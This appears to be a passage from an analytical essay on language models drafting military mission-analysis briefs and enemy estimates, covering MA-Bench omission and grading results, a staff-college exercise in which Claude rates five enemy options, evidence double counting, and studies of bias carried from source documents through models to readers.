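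Some of the omissions therefore occur because models fail to select the right material for a short brief, not because they fail to find it. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra gained 0.078 by writing briefs of about 7,000 words, but these were three times as long as before and gave the staff more to read. Giving models more time to reason made little difference, changing scores by at most 0.08 and not always upward.

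Models also did better on the most important determinations (56.9 percent) than on those one grade below (37.5 percent). This is sensible prioritizing, but an officer who skims a draft for the main points will find many of them and may assume the rest are there too.

### Facts, assumptions, the threat and the mission

| Part of the brief | Determinations made | Wrong moves committed | Wrong moves listed by the experts |
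|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 49.0% | 44.4% | 13 |
| Assumptions | 42.3% | 29.3% | 15 |
| Operational environment and threat | 47.5% | 27.3% | 18 |
| Restated mission | 54.9% | 25.3% | 15 |

The restated mission scores best on both measures. This is partly reassuring, but a draft can still have a sound mission sentence above a poor list of facts. The higher headquarters' order supplies most of what a mission sentence needs, while a list of facts draws on the whole packet, including reports that a staff shouldn't trust yet.

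For known facts, models made a listed wrong move on 44.4 percent of the occasions when they could have. This is the most alarming figure in the table, but also one of the least reliable, because it is based on only 13 items and a few badly worded or unusually tempting ones could change it substantially.

The judge may also have overcounted wrong moves. It was a language model, GPT-5.6, that read the briefs and the experts' items but not the packets. Four planners graded a sample of the same briefs, and 42 of their majority verdicts concerned wrong moves. The planners found the wrong move in about 7 of those cases, while the judge found it in about 19. If the judge overcounted by the same ratio on known facts, the true rate would be nearer 16 percent than 44.

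That correction is only rough, because the planners may also have been wrong. For a wrong move, "pass" meant that the mistake was present, which confused people, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later reworded thirteen items. The judge also listed only failed items, so a wrong move that it left out by mistake counted against the model as committed.

Agreement was better on the determinations, though still moderate. Kappa measures agreement between graders and is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Across all items, the planners' kappa with one another averaged 0.43. The judge's kappa with the planners' majority was 0.54 overall, but only 0.21 on the most serious wrong moves. The omission figures are therefore more trustworthy than the wrong-move figures, although the planners often disagreed about whether a brief had met a requirement.

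### How an assessment hardens into a fact

Even if the true rate is 16 percent, a staff needs to be able to recognize these mistakes. In the Jagged Anvil scenario, the intelligence summary presents its attribution to an Iranian proxy as a moderate-confidence assessment drawn from several sources, not as a finding. A brief that treats the attribution as confirmed loses 9 points, the largest penalty available.

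Suppose the attribution concerns an attack on a port. A model that has to reduce 70,000 characters to 3,000 words can save space by stating the attribution as fact and writing "an Iranian proxy attacked the port". The staff then has no reason to ask intelligence officers who else might have done it, the officers who write the enemy estimate start from Iran's aims, and the planners develop several ways to deter Iran. If a local group with no ties to Iran attacked the port, all of those plans address the wrong enemy and leave the group free to attack again.

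An officer could catch this error by opening the intelligence summary and comparing the level of certainty in the two texts. An officer who only confirms that the summary mentions an Iranian proxy will miss it.

Similar changes turn up in other fields. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians reported an AI summary that changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". The literature review in *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes AI summaries of research that overstate the results. People also remove uncertainty when they write summaries. In one of the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited, a doctor's remark that "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Israeli planners in 1973 treated a general's promise of early warning as a fact. Writing the brief by hand therefore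 doesn't prevent this error unless someone keeps the original uncertainty in the text.

### Seven governments in three words

Gulf Guardian shows a different kind of failure, in which every line of the brief is defensible. One table in the packet lists the governments that might help. Britain already has a patrol in the Caribbean. Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico may help with patrols and coordination but are wary of migrants traveling on to them. Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas are willing to receive Cubans until conditions in Cuba change. The United Nations refugee agency would supervise, but the terms have not yet been arranged.

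A Claude Opus 5 brief reduced the seven governments to "willing regional partners". It cited the relevant paragraph three times but named none of them, and its section on known facts didn't mention partners. An officer who followed the citations would find a paragraph about regional partners and stop checking. Another brief by the same model, written from the same packet, named all seven.

The missing names matter to anyone who has to arrange the evacuation. The brief assumed that "willing regional partners" would share the work of receiving people once the governments agreed terms. In the packet, only two of the seven, Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas, have said they are willing to receive anyone. A planner who reads the brief might expect ships to unload in six or seven countries, but needs to know how many people those two can take. To discover this, the officer checking the citation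 has to read the rest of the cited paragraph as well as check that it supports the line in the brief.

### A hundred required determinations

The pooled results become easier to picture if a staff needs exactly 100 determinations from a brief. An average draft would do this with them:

| What happened | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Made | 46.3 |
| Omitted outright | 32.3 |
| Incomplete | 4.4 |
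| In the wrong part of the brief | 1.3 |
| Incorrect or unsupported | 0.9 |
| Failed, but not classified | 14.8 |

About 46 are made and 54 fail. Of the failures, 32 occur because the draft leaves the point out, and only about one because the draft gets it wrong or asserts it without support. Another 15 are unclassified because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures by searching the judge's explanations for keywords, and the explanations for these 15 didn't match any category. Even if all 15 were errors, there would still be twice as many omissions.

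The table makes the drafts look more accurate than they are because it omits wrong moves, which are scored separately. By the judge's count, the average brief contains about four, though the true number is lower if the planners are right.

An officer who checked every line perfectly would remove the wrong moves, correct the erroneous determination, complete the incomplete ones and move the misplaced one. The brief would then contain about 53 of the 100 determinations, or 68 if a line check could also fix every unclassified failure. Even in that case, 32 would still be missing, and the draft would look more trustworthy because an officer had reviewed it.

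Real reviewers are less thorough than this, but they also sometimes notice an omission because they know the subject. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This counts against the idea that people are especially likely to overlook omissions. But a physician can compare a short reply with the patient's question in a minute, whereas a mission analysis may condense a packet as long as a short book. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the same physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

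### Starting from the sources

A reviewer can reverse the check by listing what the sources establish and then looking for each item in the brief. Fox and colleagues tested this with AI reviewers. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, some with one fact removed and others with something added or altered. Ordinary AI reviewers that saw both versions scored the flawed one lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained an addition or alteration. When a fact was missing, they did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

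Listing the facts first helped. The more sensitive of the two methods that did this flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete ones. The method is useful as a second check, but its detection rate is far too low to rely on. *One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of three commercial systems that write such notes, relies mainly on human reviewers to find failures. Both methods also failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. The phrase "willing regional partners" might cause a similar problem, since a reviewer checking for partners would find them mentioned.

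This check has a further limit for a staff. Of the 32 omissions in the average draft, about 10 are facts stated in one document, 7 have to be assembled from several, and 15 are inferred judgments. A complete list of what the packet says could recover the stated facts and perhaps help with the assembled ones, but it would not contain the judgments, because nobody wrote them down. Somebody has to infer those by thinking about the situation, as the pairs of officers writing rival problem statements would.

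A staff could also have software rank the sources, so that officers don't have to search everything. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians would include in a summary. The model lists the likely sentences that an AI summary left out. In a test on 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from these lists, against 3.3 from a system that prompted a language model to pick out what was important.

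A military version would need thousands of old packets with their finished briefs, from which it would learn what earlier staffs thought worth including. That should help with fuel states and partner governments. But if most staffs crossed rivers at bridges, the program might rank the survey of the bend upstream near the bottom.

A quicker method is to look first at the parts where drafts are weakest. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* recommends that clinicians focus on the kinds of information that AI notes most often omit. In MA-Bench, the weakest part was the commander's critical information requirements, which are what a commander must learn before making particular decisions. Models made only 30.7 percent of the determinations there, compared with 38.0 percent of those about decision points and 39.1 percent of those about objectives and criteria. Officers could write these parts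 themselves before reading the draft, which would take less time than writing a whole brief.

Running the model again may also help. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, list inconsistent output among the faults of a planning tool they built on Palantir's platform, but inconsistency can help a reviewer see what to check, such as when one draft names seven governments and another names none. Rerunning the model won't reveal anything that every draft omits.

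### Keeping the doubt attached

Labeling confidence is the most direct remedy for hardening. Each important fact would be listed with its source, its date and the source's degree of certainty. "Moderate confidence" would then stay attached to the Iranian attribution in every later product, and the engineer report on the river bridge would keep its autumn date.

Asking the model to be careful is not enough, since the MA-Bench prompt already told models to cite a source for each determination and to distinguish assumptions sharply from facts. An officer should copy the confidence label from the source, or at least check it there, because a model that left out the source's doubt may also label the claim "high". Labels also need common definitions, or one staff section will write "probable" where another would write "confirmed" for the same evidence.

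Because doctrine's tests cover only listed assumptions, a staff could also test any listed fact whose failure would change the plan. Turn Zero's *AI can run all 50 Structured Analytical Techniques* (2026), a guide for wargame designers, describes a check in which people list their assumptions and rate each for confidence and for the cost of being wrong. A staff could add what would prove the statement false and what it would then do:

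| Statement in the draft | What the source supports | What would prove it false | What the staff would reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Iranian proxy attacked the port | An attribution made with moderate confidence | Evidence that another group did it | Whom to deter |
| Regional partners will receive Cubans | Two governments are willing; terms not agreed | The Bahamas withdraws or accepts only a few hundred people | Where the ships go |
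| The bridge carries tanks | It did last autumn | Engineers find a damaged pier | Where to cross |

The Cuban row shows why this check can reveal more than a citation check. The brief's assumption has the usual form, since events will eventually confirm or refute it. But an officer who has to write down what would prove it false needs to know which governments might refuse. The officer would have to return to the packet for their names, and would then see that only two governments had offered to take anyone.

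The method takes time and is easy to do badly. For example, an entry like "New intelligence contradicts this" would fit any row and is too vague to show what to look for. A staff would probably have time to test only five or ten statements, so it should choose the ones where being wrong would do the most harm. The check also has to start from a statement in the draft, so it won't reveal an obstacle that the draft never mentions.

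### The builders of the benchmark and the newer models

Three of the four people who wrote the MA-Bench paper work for Scale AI, and the fourth works for Data Machines. Scale AI sells planning systems made of several agents, so it could gain from a test on which single models do poorly, although the paper doesn't test such a system. The top-scoring model, Muse Spark, also comes from Meta, which bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025. But the judge was an OpenAI model, and a Google model that regraded the briefs also ranked Muse Spark first. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also released the packets, items, briefs and verdicts for others to check.

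The scores predate newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than the older GPT-5.4. A similar gain over the best result would bring the top score to about 0.69, with a good deal still missing. A larger gain is possible, and it might also change the proportions of stated, inferred and omitted items.

Fewer gaps would make a draft safer to start from, but might also make officers less inclined to look for the remaining ones. MA-Bench's results describe what a staff might anchor on. They can't show whether it would, or which of these two effects would be stronger, because the planners in the study graded briefs and nobody planned an operation from one.

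An instructor could use the released briefs to test for anchoring. Two Claude Opus 5 briefs on Gulf Guardian come from the same packet, and one names the seven governments while the other, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trace in detail, doesn't. The instructor could edit them to match in every other respect and give each to a different group of officers, along with the packet. After the groups had planned the evacuation, the instructor would tell both that the Bahamas had withdrawn. Officers whose brief named the governments should see at once that they had lost one of the only two countries willing to receive people. If the other group kept sending ships to its "willing regional partners" despite having the packet, that would be evidence of anchoring.

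## Estimating the enemy's most likely action with Claude

A staff has to revise its enemy estimate whenever a new report arrives, even after finishing its mission analysis brief. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how a student group at the Army's staff college used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for this work. The group had no intelligence officer and had to choose the most likely of five enemy courses of action in its exercise. After forty reports, Claude gave one option a 60–65 percent chance and another 30–35 percent.

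Noll was a student in the group and McConnell teaches tactics at the college. They set out to demonstrate a way of working with a model and did not compare the group with one that worked without a model. They never report which option proved true, so readers can't tell whether Claude's estimate was good.

### Forty reports and five options

The scenario is set in March 2030. An enemy force may have entered an exclusion zone, and a corps commander wants to know which plan the enemy is following. The students gave Claude the scenario documents and told it to act as the corps's intelligence and operations staff, cite its sources, and stop to ask whenever information was missing or contradictory. They also wrote reusable instructions for several staff products, including a collection matrix, which assigns sensors to the commander's most important questions.

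The students entered each report word for word. Claude then assessed how it related to earlier reports, which of the commander's decisions it affected and which option it supported. Claude kept a running log so that it wouldn't lose track of earlier reports, and about every ten reports it produced a spreadsheet for the students to discuss. These were its final estimates:

| Enemy course of action | Claude's estimate | Label |
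|---|---|---|
| Envelopment at Lop Buri | 60–65% | Most likely |
| Attack at Tak Fa | 30–35% | Cannot discount |
| Either of two attacks in the Marines' sector, farther west | Below 5% | Denied |
| Positional defense | Below 5% | Denied |

The midpoints of the top two ranges add up to 95 percent, which leaves 5 percent for the other three options together. "Denied" is too strong a word for a 4 percent option, since an enemy still chooses it one time in twenty-five, and a commander who remembers only the label is treating an estimate as a fact.

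Most of the evidence for Lop Buri concerned troop movements. Radar had detected more than 120 vehicles from the enemy's 165th formation heading for that approach, and the formation's air defenses were already there. A neighboring formation had seized ground in what looked like a real attack, and enemy helicopters and special forces were concentrating on the same side. Claude also counted as evidence a communications site that could support an attack there.

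The case for Tak Fa rested on where the enemy had placed its equipment. It had brought heavy bridging equipment and a system that locates radio and radar transmitters to that approach, and its rocket launchers were too far west to support an attack at Lop Buri.

### The disagreement over the bridges

The students and Claude agreed that the bridging equipment pointed to Tak Fa, but the students considered it stronger evidence than Claude did. Rather than tell Claude to give it more weight, they left Claude's assessment alone to see whether later reports would support its view or theirs. Noll and McConnell present this as Claude misrepresenting a piece of data, but without the outcome we can't know whose weighting was better.

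The disagreement was large enough to affect the estimate. At the midpoints, Claude favored Lop Buri over Tak Fa by 62.5 to 32.5, or about 1.9 to 1. If the bridging equipment favored Tak Fa twice as strongly as Claude had allowed, the two would have been about equally likely.

The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) partly supports the students. It lists bridging equipment in forward areas among the signs of an attack and tells staffs to expect a substantial effort to cross water during a main attack. But the same list includes massed ground forces and air defenses placed well forward, and in this exercise both were heading for Lop Buri.

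How much weight to give the heavy bridges depends on how often this enemy would bring them to a secondary attack meant only to hold the defenders in place. If it brings them wherever there is a river to cross, they are weak evidence of where the main attack will come. An intelligence officer might have known the enemy's habits well enough to judge.

### A two-sided attack with no row in the table

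Noll and McConnell's account suggests that an estimate like Claude's could anchor students' thinking through the list of options, the log of reports and the choice of where to look next. They do not report that Claude's estimate had this effect in the exercise.

Claude's report suggested that the enemy might be preparing a "dual-axis attack", in which the 165th would follow whichever of the two attacks broke through first. This would explain why the tanks were heading for one approach while the bridges were at the other. But it was not one of the five options the students had to choose from.

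A simplified calculation shows how the omission can affect an estimate. Suppose a staff initially gives a 45 percent probability to an attack toward Lop Buri, 45 percent to one toward Tak Fa and 10 percent to a plan that keeps both options open. It then learns that tanks are moving toward Lop Buri and bridging equipment toward Tak Fa. Assume that each clue has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the enemy is preparing a serious attack on that approach and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, and that the clues are otherwise unrelated.

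Under either single attack, the chance of seeing both clues is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. Under the two-sided plan it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. The updated estimate is about 35 percent for each single attack and 31 percent for the two-sided plan, triple its earlier estimate. A staff that had not listed the two-sided plan would report an even split between Lop Buri and Tak Fa, and might keep collecting reports in the hope of finding that one was more likely.

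The difference affects when to move the reserve. A commander who expects the main attack at Lop Buri can send the reserve there early, but if the enemy is waiting for a breakthrough, an early move shows it which approach to use.

A staff could reasonably treat the two-sided attack as a variant of the Lop Buri option. The U.S. Army's manual expects staffs to mark the points where an enemy might switch plans, and to consider whether the enemy can make its intentions look ambiguous. The staff can classify the attack either way, as long as someone plans for it. The exercise also supplied the five options, so Claude was not responsible for the limit. But a commander who read only the percentages would not have learned that a two-sided attack was possible.

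### One clue counted five times

A running log stops a staff from forgetting early reports, but it can mislead them if it lists related reports as independent. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect.

The usual way to update an estimate is to multiply the current odds by the new clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is under one option than the other. Suppose the Lop Buri and Tak Fa options start at even odds, and a drone spots an armored column on the eastern road. If the column is twice as likely to be there under the Lop Buri option, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds become 2 to 1 for Lop Buri, a probability of 67 percent.

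Now suppose a radar, a radio intercept, a villager and an allied headquarters also report the column, and all five reports go into the log as separate clues. The odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, and the estimate rises to 97 percent. The extra reports make it nearly certain that the column exists, but they add no evidence about why it is there.

Some of the evidence for Lop Buri may have overlapped like this. Claude's report listed the 165th's vehicles and its air defenses separately, but they probably moved under the same order. Noll and McConnell do not explain how Claude turned its evidence into percentages, so Claude may have allowed for the overlap, or it may not have multiplied anything.

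Telling the model to count each source only once is unreliable, because reports often overlap only in part. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four language models puzzles whose answers could be calculated exactly. In each puzzle, two sources made three reports each, and each report was 65 percent reliable. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, about 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports were copies.

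Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were told to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, both models did so in all 744 puzzles, and their answers became less accurate. The size of the loss implies that they had been almost exactly right without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also did worse with the instruction when the errors were unrelated, but it did better when the reports were copies.

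These results are encouraging for strong models, but Shao and colleagues told the models how closely the reports were related. A staff rarely knows this precisely, but it often knows something useful, such as that the allied headquarters got its information from the same drone. Officers should enter that information with the report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models are somewhat sensitive to shared sources, so it may help even if nobody can quantify the relationship.

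People can also make the opposite mistake and react too little to new evidence. In *Improving Tactical Intelligence Analysis*, Adelman, Donnell and colleagues (1981) gave thirty Army intelligence analysts ten reports and asked them to estimate the odds of four enemy approaches. Half of the analysts used a program that did the multiplication. Those without it changed their estimates less than the reports seemed to justify, and the program reduced this tendency. The exercise had no answer key, so nobody could tell whether the larger changes made the estimates more accurate.

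While preparing the study, Adelman and colleagues found that the meaning of a report depended on the reports before it, so they told analysts to judge each report in light of all the earlier ones. Under this rule, the fifth report of the column would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely change the estimate. A staff could give a model the same instruction and ask it to show the ratio it used for each report.

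### Looking where the estimate points

An estimate can also influence which reports a staff receives. Suppose a corps has ten hours of drone flight and assigns eight to Lop Buri, because it is the leading option, and two to Tak Fa. If equal numbers of vehicles are moving steadily along both approaches, the drones will find about four times as many at Lop Buri. A staff that compares the counts without accounting for the hours flown will become more confident in Lop Buri, and may move the two Tak Fa hours there.

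A lack of reports can mislead a staff for the same reason. In its report, Claude denied the attacks in the Marines' sector partly because there were no signs of a main effort there. That absence is good evidence only if sensors were covering the sector, and Noll and McConnell don't say whether they were.

Their exercise probably couldn't have shown this effect, because the forty reports came from a script and Claude's estimate is unlikely to have changed what arrived next. In a real headquarters, the estimate could affect which reports come in later. The students had given Claude instructions for writing collection matrices, so the same model could estimate the enemy's plan and then propose where to send the sensors.

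Army analysts have shown a similar tendency without AI. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) asked intelligence analysts to name the most likely enemy approach and then gave them three batches of reports. Each batch had three reports favoring each of the two leading approaches and nine neutral ones, according to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). This balance gave analysts little reason to become more confident, but their confidence tended to rise whichever approach they had chosen. They looked for confirming reports, gave them more weight, and sometimes dismissed contrary ones as enemy deception.

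The analysts in the 1989 study stayed close to estimates they had made themselves, so the study can't show how firmly officers would hold a model's estimate. They might hold it less firmly because it isn't theirs, or more firmly because it comes with an analysis of forty reports.

### Why the most likely plan is not enough

The enemy's most likely course of action may differ from its most dangerous one, which is the option that would do the most harm to the friendly plan. Under the U.S. Army's manual, a commander approves a plan designed mainly against the most likely option but keeps ways to respond to the others, because nobody can be sure what the enemy will do. The students' task covered only the most likely option, and Claude's table did not mark the most dangerous one.

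Planning against a single option can be a mistake even when its probability is exactly right. Suppose the chances are 65 percent for Lop Buri and 35 percent for Tak Fa, and the commander has to decide where to put the reserve. The losses below are invented and count battalions:

| Position of the reserve | Loss if the attack comes at Lop Buri | Loss if it comes at Tak Fa | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
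| Behind Lop Buri | 1 | 10 | 4.15 |
| Between the two | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average loss in the first row is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 10 = 4.15 battalions. The commander does better with the reserve in the middle, although the enemy will probably attack at Lop Buri. Putting the reserve behind Lop Buri is better only if the chance of an attack at Tak Fa is below about 22 percent. If double counting raised the estimate for Lop Buri from 65 to 95 percent, the average loss with the reserve behind Lop Buri would appear to be only 1.45 battalions, and that position would wrongly seem better than the middle.

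An older practice relies less on prediction. In the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, the commander studies every friendly option against each thing the enemy is able to do. Rector, an Army major, complained in a monograph that planning often rested on one predicted enemy action instead of on what the enemy could do. Preparing for everything spreads a force thin. But a model could help with the comparison, because testing three friendly plans against five enemy options takes fifteen assessments, which a busy staff might skip.

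Rector also described a circular problem in which operations planners want a predicted enemy plan before they write their own, while intelligence planners want the friendly plan before they predict the enemy's. In Noll and McConnell's next prototype, one instance of Claude acts as chief of staff and assigns work to others, and it must always task the intelligence agent before the agent that plans maneuver. This settles the order, but it means the maneuver agent starts from the intelligence agent's estimate.

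### Evidence that the students kept an open mind

The exercise also provides evidence that the students did not anchor on Claude's framing. They argued with Claude and made it defend its assertions. They kept their own view of the bridging equipment and left Claude's different view in place as a second opinion to argue with.

Claude's report also made the rival option hard to ignore. It gave Tak Fa about a one-in-three chance, set out the evidence for it and described how the two sets of clues conflicted. It advised both friendly divisions in the enemy's path to prepare for a main attack. Israel's cabinet received much less information about the alternative in 1973, when its only intelligence estimate rated war a low probability.

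The reported disagreement was about how much weight one clue deserved, and Noll and McConnell don't mention any argument about whether the five options were the right ones. The students sometimes had to prove to Claude that it was wrong, and Claude's estimate stood until they did. Since the account gives no estimates by the students themselves, we can't tell whether arguing with Claude made their judgment more independent or drew it toward Claude's.

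### Leaving room for an unlisted option

A simple safeguard is to add an "other" row to the table. With 10 percent in that row, Claude's leading estimates would shrink to about 56 and 29 percent, which would hardly change a plan. The row is mainly useful as a reminder that the list may be incomplete. But "other" doesn't describe a specific enemy action, so the staff can't say how well a new report fits it, and the row could stay at 10 percent all week without anyone thinking about it.

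The staff therefore needs a rule for when to replace "other" with a specific option. It might do so when several important reports fit none of the listed options, or when two options keep gaining support at the same time, as Lop Buri and Tak Fa did. It would then reread the earlier reports with the new option in mind, since some may now mean something different.

After the seventh report in the 1981 study, the program calculated a 59 percent probability for one approach and 3 percent for another. An analyst overruled it and changed these to 36 and 20 percent. Adelman and colleagues saw this as a complete change in the analyst's thinking, which multiplying the old odds could not have produced. Nobody knows whether the change was correct, but a staff using a running log should have a way to make such a change.

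### Writing down estimates before reading the model's

Officers could also record their own probabilities before they see Claude's. For an important report, such as the one about the bridges, they could write down how strongly it favors each option. If an officer reads Claude's assessment and raises the estimate for Lop Buri from 50 to 60 percent, the officer can check whether Claude gave a new reason or only a number.

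Written estimates also let a staff learn from the outcome. The National Academies connect good calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy, with frequent, clear feedback like the feedback weather forecasters get. Staffs rarely get this from war, but instructors could provide it by revealing the enemy's plan after each exercise and tracking how accurate the staff's estimates are over many exercises. One result would show little, because even perfectly calibrated 62 percent estimates are wrong 38 percent of the time.

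The main drawback of recording estimates first is that officers may anchor on their own numbers instead of Claude's. In the 1981 study, four of the fifteen analysts who used the program kept overruling it and finished close to where they had started, although their own ratings of the reports implied a change. Recording estimates first is still worthwhile because several officers will probably start from different numbers, whereas everyone who reads Claude's estimate first starts from the same one.

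Asking a second model is a poor substitute for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Two instances of Claude that agree on Lop Buri may provide little more evidence than one.

### Collecting what separates the options

Of these safeguards, collecting evidence that separates the options does most to counter the tendency to look only where the estimate points. The U.S. Army's manual already tells staffs to compare the signs they would expect under each option and concentrate on the differences. A sign that is equally likely under two options has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a staff could see it a hundred times without learning which is true. For the exercise, the more useful signs might have been these invented ones:

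| What to watch | Main attack at Lop Buri | Main attack at Tak Fa | Both kept open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 165th at the last road linking the approaches | Drives past it | Turns onto it | Stops before it |
| Rocket launchers | Move east | Stay in the west | Move to where they can reach both |
| Bridging equipment | Stays packed | Goes to the river with the main force | Goes to the river ahead of any main force |

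The corps could learn more from one hour of watching the road junction than from eight hours of counting vehicles it already knows about. It would still need some sensors on the column to target it with artillery, and the enemy might stage a false move at the junction. The table also distinguishes only between options somebody has thought of, so the "other" row remains useful.

A group without an intelligence officer may benefit most from this kind of table. Cheikes and colleagues had 24 people weigh sixty pieces of evidence about three possible causes of an explosion on a battleship. Half filled in a matrix as they read, rating each piece against every cause. The matrix reduced the extra weight people gave to confirming evidence, but only among those who had never worked as analysts. The sample was small, so this difference may not hold for other groups.

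Even the best sign can come too late to act on. If the reserve needs six hours to reach Lop Buri and the 165th needs only three to get there from the junction, the reserve has to leave before anyone sees which way the 165th turns. The commander then has to choose a place for the reserve that is tolerable under all of the enemy's options.

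## Controlled studies of bias passing from documents to models to readers

An order's wording might shape a model's draft, and the draft might then shape what an officer thinks. None of the military cases separates these two steps. Researchers have studied each step under controlled conditions, though mostly with civilian material.

### A missile program given to eight models

The closest study of bias passing from documents to models comes from weapons buying. *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), an Army captain's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested whether AI could reduce the optimism that makes weapons programs late and expensive. Last gave eight language models the planning data for a real missile.

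The Army and Navy wanted the Joint Common Missile for three types of helicopter and a fighter jet. In 2004 the Pentagon approved a plan to develop every required feature in a single step, but cancelled the program six months later. A successor missile reached the troops after the services split the work in two, beginning with a simpler seeker, an existing warhead and motor, and only two of the helicopters.

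The case contained two conflicting sets of numbers. The program office's draft baseline, the document that fixes a program's cost and schedule, allowed 48 months of development and $108,000 to $120,000 per missile. An independent estimate later in the case gave 72 to 144 months and $153,000. Respondents chose among one, two and three development steps, picked a schedule and a cost, and selected reasons from a list. Last ran each model thirty times in fresh sessions and compared the answers with those of 31 acquisition professionals, whom Robert Mortlock had surveyed on the same case for a 2020 article.

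The models chose the single step in 231 of 240 runs (96 percent), compared with seven of the 31 professionals (23 percent). Seven of the eight models gave this answer every time, always with the 48-month schedule and the program office's cost. They included Claude Opus 4.6 and the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that reason at length before answering. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed two steps in nine of its 30 runs and a schedule longer than 48 months in 21.

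### How Last scored bias

Last turned each bias into a rule about which boxes a respondent had ticked:

| Bias | What counted as showing it | Professionals | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 48 months and the program's cost, citing neither the independent estimate nor the risks | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| Anchoring | 48 months and the lowest cost, with no move toward the independent estimate | 41.9% | 91.3% |
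| Planning fallacy | 48 months, while rating risk or technical maturity as very important and ignoring the independent estimate | 38.7% | 87.5% |
| Difficulty with trade-offs | Every feature kept, with no extra time or money | 54.8% | 96.3% |
| Confirmation bias | Only reasons that support the choice | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of these figures don't follow from the rules. Only 219 runs chose 48 months, so 231 runs can't have met the rule for optimism. 231 is also too high for trade-offs, because it is the number of single-step runs, and 15 of those allowed more time.

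The professionals' rates are even less reliable. Last had only the totals for each question and so could not count how many people met several conditions at once. The 14 professionals scored as optimistic and the 17 scored as bad at trade-offs add up to exactly 31. Apparently anyone who kept the program's estimates counted as an optimist, and anyone who relaxed them counted as unable to make a trade-off.

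The choices themselves are better evidence than the bias rates, though they have problems too. Last gives the share of professionals who chose 48 months as 42 percent in one place and 56.7 percent in another. Both figures are far below the models' 91 percent.

### What the comparison can support

Unlike the models, the professionals had discussed the benefits of developing weapons in increments before answering, as part of their master's course. That alone might explain much of the gap in strategy. The discussion didn't give them full hindsight, though, since none of the 31 proposed a first step like the one that later worked.

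The effective sample size is also closer to eight, the number of models, than to 240, the number of runs, because thirty identical answers from one model provide little more information than one. Last's significance tests treat each run as a separate respondent.

Last's study does not isolate anchoring, because every model saw the same baseline in the same position. To show that the number itself influenced the answers, Last would have needed a second version of the case with a different baseline, such as 60 months, or one that gave the independent estimate first. The models may have chosen 48 months because the approved requirement and the budget both supported it. Last offers a similar explanation, that the models sided with the program office because most of the material in the case backed it, and treated the independent estimate as one more data point even though its purpose is to correct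 program offices.

For a military staff, that explanation is more worrying than anchoring on the first number. A division's order, its annexes and the commander's guidance may all repeat the same view of the bridge, because the same headquarters wrote them. The report that contradicts them may be a single page. A model that weights each document by how many others agree with it would give that page very little weight, wherever it appeared in the packet.

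Weapons buying resembles mission analysis in that planners start from an approved requirement, must decide how far to trust inherited figures, and make early judgments that govern later work. Asking to postpone a required feature is also a little like asking the division whether it needs the bridge at all. But Last's respondents picked from a menu, had no enemy to consider and never wrote a problem statement. The study supports the claim that models tend to go along with what most of a packet supports, but it is a guess that they would also write a narrow problem statement.

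Broader tests suggest that the tendency varies widely. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on judgment problems covering eight cognitive biases. The models showed the biases in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases on average. Larger models usually showed less bias, as did models given more detailed prompts.

A draft can also acquire a slant that its source didn't have. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when models polished people's social media posts, they shifted the opinions in them, even when told to preserve the meaning. The shifts were moderately correlated with the models' own stated opinions (r = 0.41), but on atheism they went against those opinions. So a staff that finds a slant in a draft can't assume it came from the order.

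### Summaries that improve a bad review

Testing the second step, from the draft to the reader, requires an experiment with people. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarize product reviews and news interviews, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26 percent of cases.

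Some of those changes are probably labeling mistakes. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabeled 8 percent of sources and, independently, 8 percent of summaries, up to 15 percent of pairs could look changed because of mistakes alone. The true share is likely lower, because texts that are hard to label tend to have summaries that are also hard to label.

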